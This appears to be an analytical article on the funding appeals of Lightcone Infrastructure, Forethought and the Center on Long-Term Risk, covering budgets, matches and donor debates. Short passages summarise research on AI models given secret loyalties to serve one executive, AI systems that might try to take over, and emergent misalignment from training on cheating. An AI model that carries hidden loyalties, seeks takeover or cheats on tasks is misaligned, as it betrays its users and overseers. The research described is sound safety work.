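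The progress bar on Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising page stood at $1,622,401 at one point. Habryka had planned to show it until New Year, but he kept the drive open into January after finding that about half the donors wanted to give before the tax year ended and half after. Lightcone announced the close on 19 January 2025, reporting just over $2.1 million and expecting another $100,000 to $200,000 from gifts still under discussion. The bar counted donations from any source, so the total doesn't show how much came from the site's ordinary users.

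Lightcone had reached about 70% of its target. Habryka thought it would have "some difficulties in the coming year", but wrote that missing $2 million would probably have meant closing or making very extensive cuts. The appeal had ended with the claim that Lightcone needed $3 million to survive the year. Both statements can be true, since $2 million would keep it open until November and leave ten months to raise the rest. But a donor in December who believed that anything under $3 million meant closure would have misjudged the effect of a gift.

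Lightcone later found the rest. Its net spending in 2025 was $3.1 million, almost exactly as planned: $0.4 million for the venue, $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, and the late $1 million interest payment. Donations that year came to almost the same amount. If that total includes the drive, donors gave about $1 million outside it, which closed the gap later.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the most likely source of much of that million, though the totals alone aren't enough to confirm it. It was the only one of Lightcone's three big funders still giving, but Habryka estimated that about half its recommenders usually had to abstain because they were friends of Lightcone's staff. Tallinn and the fund's parent organisation had also provided the $1.7 million that settled the FTX lawsuit, on the understanding that Tallinn would pay only half of any future award until the withheld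 halves added up to $1.29 million. Under those terms, recommenders would have to award Lightcone $2 million for it to receive $1 million.

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism movement, was another possible source of funding. As of December 2024, Lightcone had never applied, because Habryka helped manage a sister fund and thought the conflict of interest would be too awkward. He was confident that the fund would otherwise have viewed an application favourably.

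### What the shortage cost in the meantime

Lightcone's staff bore the clearest cost. For the six to eight months before the appeal, Lightcone had paid its core team half their normal salaries on average. Habryka took no salary, and at the end of 2023 he had given Lightcone about $300,000 of his own money, mostly from cryptocurrency that had risen in value.

He put the average full salary at around $190,000. If that applies to all six core staff, half pay would have saved Lightcone about $570,000 a year. Over those months it would have saved between $285,000 and $380,000, in effect making the staff among its largest donors.

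The $1.4 million budget for core staff assumed full pay, so over half a million dollars of the $3 million request would have gone to restoring salaries. At half pay, Lightcone would have needed about $2.3 million for the year. The $2.1 million from the drive, the $200,000 already in the bank and the late gifts Habryka expected would have come to slightly more than that. This rough calculation suggests that the $3 million target was the cost of running Lightcone normally, and that the drive raised about enough to run it on the reduced pay its staff had been accepting. Habryka didn't think that arrangement could last. He expected to lose people, or to start advising them to take jobs elsewhere.

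The pay cuts and the late interest payment came before the drive, so they resulted from losing the earlier funders, not from ending the drive $900,000 short. The effects of that shortfall are harder to find. Lightcone spent what it had planned to spend in 2025, and the shortfall may have caused only an anxious year of looking for the money.

Fundraising also took staff time, whose value is hard to estimate. Habryka wrote a very long appeal, then spent weeks answering questions about salaries, page designs and foreign tax deductions. When a reader offered to help sell Lighthaven to corporate clients, which might have brought in money, Habryka said he would get in touch once the "fundraising hustle" had calmed down.

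### The argument over salaries

A pseudonymous commenter divided the $1.4 million by six and got about $230,000 per person, then asked whether Lightcone had considered halving salaries and whether it needed all six people. Habryka replied that Lightcone had already halved salaries. The $230,000 also included payroll taxes, insurance, food and office space, and the median salary was about $160,000.

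Lightcone's policy was to pay roughly 70% of what staff could earn in similar industry jobs. At half that rate, staff earned about a third of their market pay. Habryka thought it was reasonable to ask people to give up 30% of their market pay, but not 70%. He also wanted to hire one or two more people, partly for work that would bring in revenue. After reading his answers, the commenter said they would probably donate.

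Another reader took Lightcone's graphs to show about 4,000 monthly users, set aside roughly half of them as students, lurkers and others unlikely to pay, and estimated that the forum cost about $1,000 a year for each remaining user. Habryka replied that his graphs were misleading because they showed monthly averages of weekly figures. About 10,000 logged-in people used the site each month, or about 230,000 people including visitors who didn't log in. With those counts, the reader's figure of $2 million a year comes to $200 per logged-in user, or about $9 per visitor. The reader gave $200, about five times what they considered sensible for any other site.

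### The price of the venue

The same pseudonymous commenter asked whether Lightcone could charge its venue clients more. Over the previous year, Lightcone had set many of its prices halfway between its own cost of hosting an event and the most the client would pay before preferring another venue. For example, if a client would pay at most $60,000 to hold a conference at Lighthaven and hosting it would cost Lightcone $30,000, Lightcone would charge $45,000, and each side would gain $15,000.

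The commenter thought this too generous for an organisation facing bankruptcy. If Lighthaven closed, its regular clients would lose their whole share of the benefit, so they should be willing to pay close to their maximum. In the example, Tern would pay $60,000, a third more. As in Tern's case, clients reported that the venue was worth on average about twice what it cost to host them. Charging every client its maximum would therefore have raised 2024 revenue by about $600,000, which would have covered most of the venue's $800,000 loss.

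Habryka agreed that the formula had been generous and said he had moved towards ordinary bargaining. He wasn't sure the change had won Lightcone a bigger share, because clients also have strong feelings about fairness. He expected to raise prices in 2025, mainly because more groups wanted dates than Lighthaven could offer. Revenue rose by 78% that year, but the campus had been out of use for much of 2024, so the increase can't all be due to higher prices.

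Higher prices would help Lightcone more than the field, because many of its clients are nonprofits that depend on the same donors. An extra $15,000 from Tern would have to come out of Tern's own budget. Habryka also used the formula to estimate that Lighthaven was worth about a third more to its clients than they paid, and he argued that anyone who would fund those clients should be willing to fund the venue too. The estimate may be too low, because clients could get a lower price by understating their maximum.

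### What more money would achieve

Several commenters valued LessWrong highly but doubted that extra money would improve it much. A donor who gave $3,000 thought money beyond the $3 million needed to avoid substantial downsizing would probably do more good elsewhere. Another reader called the site a clear success and worried that new features might make it worse.

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who had worked on its grants to Lightcone made the argument most carefully. Open Philanthropy had asked people doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, about 200 in 2020 and 350 in 2023, what had influenced their careers. The 2020 results put LessWrong's cost at $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $273 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The grantmaker thought the method was broadly sound but rough, and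 poor at detecting harm because the people surveyed were mostly those the field had helped.

Figures like these are averages over past spending, and the grantmaker's main point was that they are a poor guide to what the next dollar would achieve. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so the site might do nearly as well with less money. The grantmaker guessed that returns diminished three to ten times more steeply than for many other grantees, but called this "a very made-up number". Even so, they thought Lightcone could reasonably be among the best choices for readers who shared its goals.

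Habryka replied that the old LessWrong had kept its servers and moderators but lost its developers, and that it fell into disuse surprisingly quickly, partly because it never adapted to mobile phones. He thought the new site would die slowly within three or four years if development slowed sharply, and that AI chatbots would force it to adapt in a similar way. By his own uncertain estimate, 15–20% of new users already came because a chatbot had recommended the site. The reader who had worried about new features found the comparison with the old site persuasive and became more optimistic. If Habryka is right, some of the funding that appears to be for growth is needed to maintain the site. But his argument relies on one previous decline, and other things besides the number of developers changed in those years.

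One critic thought LessWrong might be doing harm by drawing discussion away from independent blogs and encouraging groupthink. A member of the site's moderation team tested the first concern by counting comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. In early 2017, before the relaunch, 21 posts drew 284 comments. In 2020, 17 posts drew 259 comments on the blog and another 349 on LessWrong. This is evidence against the claim that LessWrong drew discussion away from blogs, at least for one popular writer, but it doesn't measure the quality of the comments, which was the critic's main concern.

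Some donors wanted to fund only one half of Lightcone. The critic would have given only to Lighthaven, while another person gave only $500 because he thought most of a larger gift would go to the venue. Habryka told him the reverse was true, since Lighthaven was close to breaking even and LessWrong was the part that needed support. He also said there was no practical way to earmark a gift. A colleague calculated that a little under half of the year's money would go to the venue, counting the late interest payment and a share of staff time.

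The donor doubled his gift after these replies, but the 2025 accounts support some of his concern. The venue used $1.4 million of the $3.1 million, or 45%, not counting any of the staff time charged to other projects. He had also predicted that large donors would prevent a bankruptcy, that small gifts like his might therefore matter less, and that Lightcone would be stuck in "perpetual fundraising mode". Lightcone was asking the public for money again by December 2025.

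## Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 appeal and its warning of closure

Lightcone Infrastructure had less than a month of runway when it published its next appeal on 13 December 2025. It needed about $2 million to get through 2026 and hoped to raise $3 million. Habryka expected to close the organisation and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million.

Lightcone's balance was low partly because it paid two years' mortgage interest in 2025. It would owe only one payment in 2026, so it could continue the same work with about $1 million less from donors.

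### What each amount would buy

| Raised | What Habryka expected to do |
|---|---|
| Under $1.4M | Close, sell Lighthaven and find a new home for LessWrong's content |
| $1.4M | Survive by borrowing against the building next door |
| $2M | Carry on as before, add a major project and hire one or two people |
| $3M | Try out more staff and contractors, start new projects and build up some reserves |

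The $1.4 million level relied on the loan that Lightcone had kept as a fallback since 2024. Habryka estimated that it would cost $70,000 a year in interest and would reduce the venue's income by another $30,000 to $50,000, because the lender would restrict how Lightcone used the building. He didn't say how much he would borrow. A $600,000 loan would cover the difference between $1.4 million and $2 million, and $70,000 a year would be nearly 12% interest, which would fit his remark that lenders had offered poor terms. But he also told a reader that raising only $1.4 million would mean major cuts, so he may have expected to borrow less.

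The $2 million level was close to Lightcone's 2025 net spending of $2.1 million, excluding the overdue interest. Lightcone would therefore have to fund the new project and the extra hires from roughly the same budget, plus the $100,000 to $200,000 of additional revenue that Habryka expected from the venue.

Above $2 million, he listed projects without giving their costs. One was a set of writing and thinking tools for LessWrong that use language models. His team had tried to build them in late 2024 but decided that the models weren't good enough. He also wanted to produce more public communication about AI risk, perhaps including video, and to build systems for distributing the large donations he expected from employees of the AI company Anthropic. Some of the third million would be savings, so that Lightcone wouldn't run out of money again a year later.

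The progress bar on the appeal marked $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, but not the survival threshold of $1.4 million. Two readers said they had mistaken the $1 million mark for that threshold, one of them after reading the warning in the text. Habryka replied that $1.4 million wasn't a natural milestone and that marking it would make donors focus too much on it. But a donor who misread the bar might have relaxed when it passed $1 million, $400,000 short of the threshold.

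### A match cut in half

SFF matched donations to the appeal at 12.5%, half the 25% Lightcone had applied for. The other half counts as repayment of the $1.7 million advance for the FTX settlement. Tallinn is recovering $1.29 million of that advance, so the remaining $410,000 is in effect a gift.

If a donor gave $8,000, a 25% match would be worth $2,000. Tallinn would pay Lightcone $1,000 and count the other $1,000 as repayment of the advance. The match applied to the first $2.6 million of donations, so Lightcone could receive at most $325,000 and pay off another $325,000 of the advance.

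Because the match was smaller, donors had to give more to reach each target. The table assumes that matching money counts towards the targets, as it did on the progress bar.

| Level | Donors must give with a 12.5% match | Donors would have given with a 25% match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4M | $1.24M | $1.12M | $0.12M |
| $2M | $1.78M | $1.60M | $0.18M |
| $3M | $2.68M | $2.40M | $0.28M |

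The withheld half still benefits Lightcone, because it brings forward the day when SFF's awards arrive in full. Habryka told donors that a fully successful drive would bring Lightcone very close to that day. If so, earlier SFF awards must already have repaid most of the other $965,000 and given Lightcone about the same amount in cash, because Tallinn pays one half and keeps the other.

Habryka reported that grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in the middle of 2025 let Lightcone pay the overdue interest without borrowing. He didn't give the amounts, but judging by the repayment arithmetic, most of the money probably came from SFF.

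Donors had until the end of March 2026 to use the match, according to *my 2025 donations so far*, which lists a $100,000 gift to Lightcone. SFF matched the gift, but the donor hadn't known it would, so the match brought Lightcone more money without helping to persuade the donor.

### Why some people did not give

A donor who had given $100,000 the year before decided not to give this time, and posted the messages they had sent Habryka explaining why. The donor thought LessWrong was great and deserved money for its past work alone, but was unenthusiastic about most of Lightcone's other projects, including its conferences and its campaigns to influence public opinion. They would have preferred someone else to take over Lighthaven and one or two people to keep LessWrong running, so that the rest of the team could do research or build something new.

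Two websites that Lightcone built were among the projects that put this donor off. One was for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligent AI that the AI Futures team published in April 2025. The other was for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the Democratic Party to adopt more popular positions. Habryka counted both among the year's successes. *AI 2027* had more than nine million views, and Lightcone built the *Deciding to Win* site in under a week. But the *Deciding to Win* team had asked him to add a note that hiring Lightcone didn't mean endorsing its other work. The donor thought that working so hard for a coalition unwilling to be associated with Lightcone was a fragile strategy.

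A member of Lightcone's staff replied that the team already worked mostly alone or in pairs on separate projects. The team had discussed putting LessWrong into maintenance mode and had repeatedly decided against it. The staff member also thought public persuasion about AI would have much effect for only another year or two. The donor answered that AI companies would get the world's attention without help, and that the harder task was to work out what to say once people were listening.

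Another reader defended the websites because they got officials to read long arguments instead of watching television. The donor compared the design to printing a report as a glossy brochure. Neither had evidence of how *AI 2027* had affected its readers' views, and Habryka himself said it wasn't obvious that the attention had done good.

*AI 2027* also shows how donations to Lightcone can subsidise other groups. The project cost the two organisations roughly $750,000. The AI Futures team was also short of money, so it paid Lightcone about $100,000, which didn't cover the salaries of the people who worked on the project. Habryka gave Lightcone about 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact, while the AI Futures team estimated nearer 15%. *Deciding to Win* paid the market rate, so donors who disliked its politics probably weren't subsidising it. One reader still worried that it would alienate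 people on the far left and the centre right, but admitted they would also have objected if the appeal had left it out.

Habryka included some unfavourable assessments in the appeal. One evaluator used made-up numbers to explain why they preferred to fund policy work. In the example, there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point on average for a given donation, and Lightcone makes every one of them 20% better, so a donation to Lightcone is worth two points. If well-chosen policy work is worth five, it is the better choice, although Lightcone still beats the average. Lightcone would have to improve everything by 50% to match policy work. Nobody knows the true percentage, so two people who both admire LessWrong can disagree about whether to donate to Lightcone.

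Most of the endorsements in the appeal came from people with ties to Lightcone. Mowshowitz called Lightcone his top choice for donations, but disclosed that he sat on the board of its former parent organisation and had long known everyone involved. Scott Alexander recommended the drive in *Open Thread 413* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He had helped to write *AI 2027*, and his readers' Berkeley meetups take place at Lighthaven. The people who know Lightcone's work best are often those who use it, so these ties don't make the endorsements wrong, but they do make it difficult for an outsider to find a well-informed opinion from someone with no stake in the result.

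Cost came up, as it had in 2024. A commenter argued that LessWrong didn't need $1.4 million a year, because a frugal team could run a site of that size for a tenth or even a hundredth as much. A tenth would be $140,000, which is less than Lightcone had budgeted for one core employee in 2024. A hundredth would be $14,000, and hosting and software alone had cost $120,000. These figures don't refute the commenter's broader point that Lightcone chooses to spend far more than the minimum.

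Habryka answered that no ready-made software does what LessWrong does, and that online forums had been declining for decades. Moderation also took more work in 2025 because the number of new posts had more than tripled, many of them written by AI in breach of the site's rules. His team built tools that cut processing time by about 40%. The team also spent about eight staff-months rebuilding the site's underlying code, which would have cost around $150,000 at the 2024 rate. He said his staff disagreed about whether this had been worthwhile.

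Like some donors in 2024, the same commenter disliked having to fund all of Lightcone to support LessWrong. Habryka agreed that this was a problem and compared it to investors who want shares in DeepMind but can only buy Google. He argued that earmarking wouldn't help because Lightcone would spend more on LessWrong than it was likely to receive in earmarked gifts. If Lightcone already planned to spend $1 million on the site, for example, $500,000 in earmarked gifts wouldn't change the site's budget.

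Mikhail Samin, a past donor, had published a post advising people not to give, and Habryka quoted its summary in the appeal. Samin objected that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken at an event at Lighthaven, and that Habryka was willing to rent the venue to AI companies. He said he knew donors who regretted their gifts after learning this. In the comments on the appeal, he argued that giving to an impartial venue was like giving to a good conference hotel.

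Habryka rejected the comparison. He said that Lighthaven sought out clients whose work he thought valuable and charged premiums, potentially enormous ones, to clients he thought harmful. But he said he wouldn't stop a client from inviting a speaker he disagreed with, because he thought vetoing speakers would make open discussion impossible. Samin then quoted a 2024 comment in which Habryka said he would rent to AI companies' teams at a fair price and "maybe somewhat more as a tax". Habryka replied that the policy hadn't changed. He said Google DeepMind's alignment team might get a discount and Anthropic's might pay slightly extra, while an OpenAI team working on more powerful models would pay much more.

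He conceded that a reader could reasonably have taken the earlier comment to mean a modest surcharge at most. Donors in 2024 could not have known that the surcharge went as high as he later described. But now that he has explained the policy, the disagreement is over whether a venue should take such clients at any price, and donors can decide that without knowing anything about Lightcone's accounts.

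Samin's post also contained a personal complaint. He said he had told Habryka about another group's plans so that the two could cooperate, and had only afterwards asked him not to use the information for anything else. Habryka replied that he hadn't agreed to any condition beforehand and had already told some people. Two commenters said there was too little detail to judge what had happened.

Other people held back because of their own finances. One reader, who still considered Lightcone among the best giving opportunities of its kind, wasn't donating to any charity while their family's finances were unsettled. Another had a large medical bill and asked Habryka how much to give. He suggested a symbolic amount and told them to build up their savings first.

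A change in finances also led one couple to give more. They gave $100,000, about twice as much as the year before, and said this was mostly because less of their money was tied up in private companies. The increase made up for about half of the money Lightcone lost when the $100,000 donor withdrew.

### What came in

Lightcone Infrastructure's Every.org donation page opened shortly before the appeal with a goal of $2 million. By June 2026 it had received $1,457,155. By late August the total had grown by only $1,200, to $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, so the drive had effectively ended.

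That can't be the full result. About 600 people gave in the previous drive, and it is unlikely that nearly nine in ten of them stopped. Habryka's Manifund account shows four more gifts around the turn of the year, totalling $145,000. Lightcone withdrew exactly that sum in two transfers soon afterwards, which is unsurprising given how little it had in the bank.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Every.org, up to August 2026 | $1,458,355 |
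| Manifund, around the end of 2025 | $145,000 |
| SFF match at 12.5% | about $200,000 |
| Total | about $1.8M |

This estimate assumes that the Every.org figure excludes both the match and the Manifund gifts. If it includes them, Lightcone raised about $1.46 million by these routes, still just above the survival threshold. The drive probably came close to the $2 million needed to continue as before. Another $174,000 in matched gifts would have reached that amount, and Lightcone had several other ways to receive money. One British donor gave £5,000 through a charity that handles tax relief on gifts to America. Some donors abroad gave to a charity in their own country while an American gave the same amount to Lightcone in exchange. Donors of large cryptocurrency gifts could arrange them directly with Habryka to avoid the platform's 1% fee.

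Lightcone probably could not reach its $3 million goal, because it would have needed more than $1 million in gifts beyond those the two platforms recorded.

Lightcone was still raising money for LessWrong and Lighthaven in August 2026, eight months after the warning. According to an analysis posted on LessWrong in June, Lighthaven's projected revenue for the year was $3.5 million, up from about $3.2 million, but its autumn bookings were sparse. It is less clear whether Lightcone made the hires Habryka had planned or cut any staff.

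### How literally to take the warning

Lightcone had good reason to worry because it had almost no cash and little to fall back on if it got less than $1.4 million. Its plan for surviving on that amount already included borrowing against its building. Habryka also didn't expect the EA Infrastructure Fund to help again, because the fund's leadership was changing and he thought the new managers would be more concerned about their reputation.

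Lighthaven was also about to lose its biggest client. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, was moving its summer programme elsewhere. It had booked the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, over a third of the venue's revenue. Habryka expected to earn more per day from other clients eventually, but not to fill all the empty dates during 2026. In some weeks, he said, a $100,000 booking would help Lightcone as much as a $70,000 donation.

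The danger was less immediate than a month of runway suggests. Based on the 2025 figures, Lighthaven earns about $50,000 a month more than it costs to run, before interest, while LessWrong and the other projects use about $140,000 a month. Lightcone therefore needed roughly $90,000 a month from donors, or about $900,000 from January through October 2026, plus another $1 million for the November interest payment. With $1 million from the drive, it could probably have operated for most of the year. A responsible manager would start winding down much earlier, since staff need notice and clients book months ahead. Even so, the closure Habryka warned of depended largely on whether Lightcone could make the November payment.

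That payment goes to Tallinn, who had already let Lightcone pay a year's interest several months late. Lightcone has estimated that the campus is worth about $20 million, the size of the mortgage. A sale at that price would free Lightcone from the interest, but all the money would go to Tallinn. Habryka has also said that a company belonging to Tallinn owns all of the equity in Lighthaven, which seems to mean that the company would receive the property's value, not that it is named on the deed. Tallinn could have postponed the interest again or found someone else to run the venue, but he had no obligation to do either.

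Lightcone also had assets beyond its bank balance. Donors to the previous drive had given it shares in private companies, which Habryka expected to sell during the year. He expected Lightcone to benefit considerably but didn't say what the shares were worth. Lightcone spent around $300,000 on property tax in 2025 and had applied for an exemption. If the application succeeds, the authorities will refund what Lightcone has paid since applying, but Habryka thought decisions took two to three years, and Lightcone had been waiting for just over one.

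Habryka said he expected to close Lightcone if it raised less than $1.4 million and also lacked firm enough commitments of more money. The decision would have been partly his own, because he didn't think he would be willing to run LessWrong on a much smaller budget in the long run, though someone else might have been.

One of Habryka's replies to a donor suggests he thought closure was fairly unlikely. The donor, who might have more to give in a year, asked how Lightcone valued money now against money later. Habryka put the difference at around 15% a year, and certainly no more than 25%. At 15%, $1,000 in December 2025 would be worth about as much as $1,150 a year later. The difference would have been far larger if he had thought Lightcone would probably close without the donor's money. However, he may have answered after the drive had begun to go well, and a single donor's gift was unlikely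 to decide whether Lightcone closed.

Another reader asked whether Lightcone only had to survive until Anthropic's employees became rich enough to fund it. Habryka thought there was about a 35% chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026. But he didn't want more than about 40% of Lightcone's funding to come from employees of the leading AI companies. He feared that such donors would tend to think alike and could all stop giving at once if Lightcone disagreed with them, and he regretted relying so heavily on Open Philanthropy. He didn't apply the limit to DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considered more independent. He expected Lightcone to benefit mainly because Anthropic money would fund other groups, leaving those groups' usual donors with more to give elsewhere.

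Lightcone passed the threshold, so its appeal does not show whether it would have closed below that amount. Lightcone had made up its shortfall after the 2024 drive, but it entered 2026 with one fewer funder likely to cover another.

As of 28 November 2026, the latest fundraising update on Habryka's Manifund page was from December 2025. Lightcone published that appeal in the middle of the month, so another may follow in December 2026. A donor gave $15,000 on the page on 17 November, and the next $1 million of interest was due that month.

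## Appeals for growth by Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk

Forethought posted its 2025 appeal on 21 November on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as cost-effectively as they can. It had enough money for nearly thirteen months and wanted more to hire people it couldn't otherwise afford, rather than to stay open. Lightcone had less than one month's money when it launched its own appeal three weeks later.

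Forethought is a nonprofit company based in Oxford. Its founders were Max Dalton, who directs it; Amrit Sidhu-Brar, who runs its operations; William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start the effective altruism movement; and Tom Davidson, who had studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy. Forethought studies which problems matter most if AI soon becomes much more capable than people, and calls this research macrostrategy. It published more than twenty papers in its first year.

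### What the $3.9 million would buy

The best known of those papers concerns AI-enabled coups. A person who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that do those jobs might not, especially if someone has built in a secret loyalty, so that a model appears to serve its users but actually serves, say, one executive. Forethought wanted to support research on detecting such loyalties, help AI companies guard against them, and hand its work on the command of autonomous military systems to groups better placed to pursue it.

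The appeal also covered newer subjects, including what rights, if any, to give digital minds and who should control resources in space. Forethought planned to explore the space question with the philosopher Toby Ord. It hoped to advise companies on the documents that set out how their models should behave, and to study whether people could make deals with AI systems that might otherwise try to take over. Some of the money would go to fellowships and events to bring other people into these fields.

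Forethought published two budgets for 2026: a baseline of $4.1 million for the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, and an expansion budget of $5.1 million for 16.02. It needed $2.4 million to continue the baseline from mid-December 2026 to June 2027, and $3.9 million to pay for the expansion as well. The expansion therefore accounted for roughly $1.5 million of the $3.9 million.

| Part of the request | Amount |
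|---|---|
| Baseline work, mid-December 2026 to June 2027 | $2.4M |
| Extra staff and projects during 2026 | about $1M |
| The same staff and projects in the first half of 2027 | about $0.5M |
| Total | $3.9M |

Only about $1.5 million of this growth appeal would have paid for growth, and the rest would have lengthened the runway. The extra $1 million in 2026 is roughly $320,000 for each additional full-time post, including projects and overheads, the same as the average cost per post in the baseline.

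Even Forethought's baseline may have included some growth. It expected to hire at least three researchers, and possibly more if donors gave enough, which suggests it could already afford the first three.

June 2027 was about eighteen months away. With a target of twelve months, Forethought would have had no gap on its baseline at all.

### The applicants it might have to turn away

Forethought had advertised for researchers in October and was still assessing applicants when it published the appeal. Dalton wrote that the applicants were better than he had expected, and that Forethought might soon want to offer jobs or grants to more people than it could fund. He didn't say that it had turned anyone away. He called donations a good but high-variance bet, since the organisation was young and he couldn't see a sensible way to quantify its impact.

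Forethought could have hired everyone it wanted and spent the year raising the money to keep them. Running the baseline from January to mid-December 2026 costs about $3.9 million. At the expansion rate of $425,000 a month, that would last a little over nine months, to early October, and longer in practice because the new staff would have started at different times. But a researcher leaving a secure job for a new organisation will probably ask what happens in October, and a careful director will not want to give an uncertain answer.

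The size of the gap also depended on whether the previous year's donors would give again. *Research on how to navigate the transition*, Forethought's Manifund application from about the same time, reports $5.2 million raised in the preceding twelve months, slightly more than a year's expansion budget. If donors had given as much again, Forethought would have filled the $3.9 million gap with $1.3 million left over. The appeal counted none of this possible income, which was defensible because a first year's gifts may not recur. When Forethought launched, a reader asked why it would not name the two wealthy donors behind it. If those two gave much of the $5.2 million, the next year's income depended heavily on their decisions.

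Forethought had also tried the largest source of money in the field. Staff at Coefficient Giving had assessed it favourably and were recommending it to donors, as was Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. But Coefficient's main backer, Good Ventures, had recently confirmed that Forethought did not suit its preferences. When a reader asked why, Forethought said it couldn't speak for Good Ventures, and the reader replied that they trusted Coefficient's judgement more anyway. Forethought was left looking for private donors who shared its unusual interests, and Dalton said few of them gave enough to easily fill the gap.

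When Forethought's appeal opened, American donors could deduct gifts from their taxes, but most British donors couldn't because Forethought is not a British charity. One reader said this would put off many people who give medium-sized sums. Forethought had arranged British tax relief by 1 December, ten days into the appeal. It also said it was happy to take money from employees of the leading AI companies, but would monitor their share of its funding.

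The most useful outside opinion on the size of the need came from Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and Manifund regrantor who had invited Forethought to apply. From talking to grantmakers, he thought large donors were unlikely to fill the gap. Yet he described his own gift as helping Forethought feel comfortable with fast growth and a longer runway, "rather than something critical or deeply counterfactual". He gave anyway, partly because he didn't think donors should give only when no one else will, and partly because he had found no better use for his regranting budget. He hadn't read much of Forethought's research and was relying on the judgment of people he respected.

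### What can be pieced together about 2026

MIRI published the exact total raised in its December fundraiser. Forethought does not appear to have published a total, so this section relies on its staff list and job advertisements instead.

Forethought's staffing and recruitment suggest that enough money came in. By 22 November 2026, its *About us* page listed fourteen people, which falls between the two budgets' staffing levels. Without new gifts, the money for the baseline would have run out about three weeks later. Lightcone's history shows that a group can operate with that little money left, but Forethought had wanted eighteen months of runway, and in August it was advertising for someone to join its operations team. Its *Careers* page also invited researchers to register their interest, with a separate form for those who wanted to work on extreme concentrations of power, the subject of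 its coups research. Recruiting with only four months of money left would have been rash, so donors had probably given a good part of the $2.4 million by then, though the evidence can't show whether they also paid for the expansion.

The fourteen names can't be counted directly as full-time posts, because some people may work part-time and the budgets may have included people who joined or left during the year. Avi Parrack, who worked on space and governance, had left by November, when he appeared on a podcast in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard introduced Fin Moorhouse as a Forethought research fellow in April. He was not among the fourteen in November, though he may have stayed on as an affiliate.

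Linch Zhang is the clearest example of a 2026 hire. In May, his Forethought biography described him as a visiting scholar and a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, and by November he was a research fellow. Hazel Browne may be another. Her Forethought biography lists her previous job as researcher and grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which took that name only in November 2025, although Forethought could have updated the wording later. Stefan Torges, whose job is to turn the research into policy, joined before 2026. A comment under *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, written during the autumn 2025 hiring round, already mentions him as a recent arrival.

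Forethought had said that extra donations would affect how much it could support people outside its staff, for instance through visiting fellowships. Its visitors in 2026 included Zhang; Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who stayed from February to July; and Tamera Lanham, who had worked on alignment at Anthropic. Forethought also reported in *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026) that it was working on space governance and on evaluating the character of AI models. So at least some of what the appeal described went ahead, either because donors paid for it or because Forethought could have afforded it anyway.

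The gifts that paid for the rest may never become public. Forethought says that private individuals fund it. Longview steers donors of more than $100,000 towards private funds and sends its reports on those funds to the donors instead of publishing them. It says this lets it support confidential and riskier projects. Outsiders would not be able to find a gift made to Forethought through one of these funds.

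It isn't clear whether Forethought will run another appeal in December 2026. In June, its *Donate* page still directed readers to the 2025 fundraiser for its plans and budget. In late November, the group welcomed support but didn't name a sum.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked for $400,000, about a tenth as much, in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, which managing director Tristan Cook posted on 4 December 2025. CLR studies s-risks, outcomes in which advanced AI causes suffering on an enormous scale, and in particular how to stop powerful AI systems from fighting or threatening one another.

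Much of CLR's recent work concerns the personas that language models take on. Its researchers helped with the first paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in general. They later showed that training on examples of a model cheating on its tasks could have the same effect, as could training on data with no misbehaviour in it. CLR also led work on inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. The model then learns to misbehave when asked and is less likely to do so otherwise. Anthropic found that the technique helped prevent the harm that follows from training on cheating.

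The other main strand, safe Pareto improvements, is more theoretical. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way two parties bargain that leaves both at least as well off as they would have been, however the bargaining turns out. For example, two AI systems that would go to war over territory if they failed to agree could commit beforehand to simulate the war and accept its result. The same side would win, but neither would suffer the damage. CLR was drafting proposals to persuade AI companies to build their systems to bargain this way.

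Jesse Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director in January 2025. Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director, but Taylor left in August. Niels Warncke went on to lead the experimental work. CLR continued its most important activities for recruiting and advising newcomers, but gave the rest lower priority because so many people had left.

CLR sought $400,000 to help pay for one to three experimental researchers, one more theoretical researcher, a community coordinator and computing costs. Some of this looks like an attempt to restore earlier capacity rather than expand. CLR wanted the theoretical researcher to "ensure continuity", and the coordinator would take over work that had shrunk after the departures.

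The sum also looks small for three to five people. Under CLR's twelve-month reserve rule, hiring someone who costs $100,000 a year requires $100,000 to pay them for 2026 and another $100,000 in reserves by the end of the year. At that rate, $400,000 would pay for two people and no computing. CLR may have expected other income, since grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute were already supporting one of its projects, or it may have planned to hire late in the year.

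It is also unclear how much of the $400,000 CLR received and whether it made the planned hires. But the plan is specific enough for a donor to check. CLR had no community coordinator when it made the request, so if it has one now, that part of the plan worked.

### What an unfilled request for growth shows

The effect of leaving an expansion request unfilled is easy to overlook, and just as easy to exaggerate, because no one can identify the papers that were never written. If Forethought lacks the money for its fourth new researcher, the candidate stays in another job and nobody outside the hiring committee learns their name. A shortfall at Lightcone is more visible, because its staff take half pay and it misses an interest payment.

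Suppose the Tern Institute interviews twenty people, wants to hire five and can pay for three. The fourth takes a job at another AI safety group and the fifth takes one at a bank. Tern's director could truthfully report that it lost two good researchers for lack of money. The field lost the fifth person's work, but for the fourth it lost only the difference between what that person would have achieved at Tern and what they achieved elsewhere, which could be negative. Tern would also have hired its three favourites, so the two it lost were ones it ranked lower.

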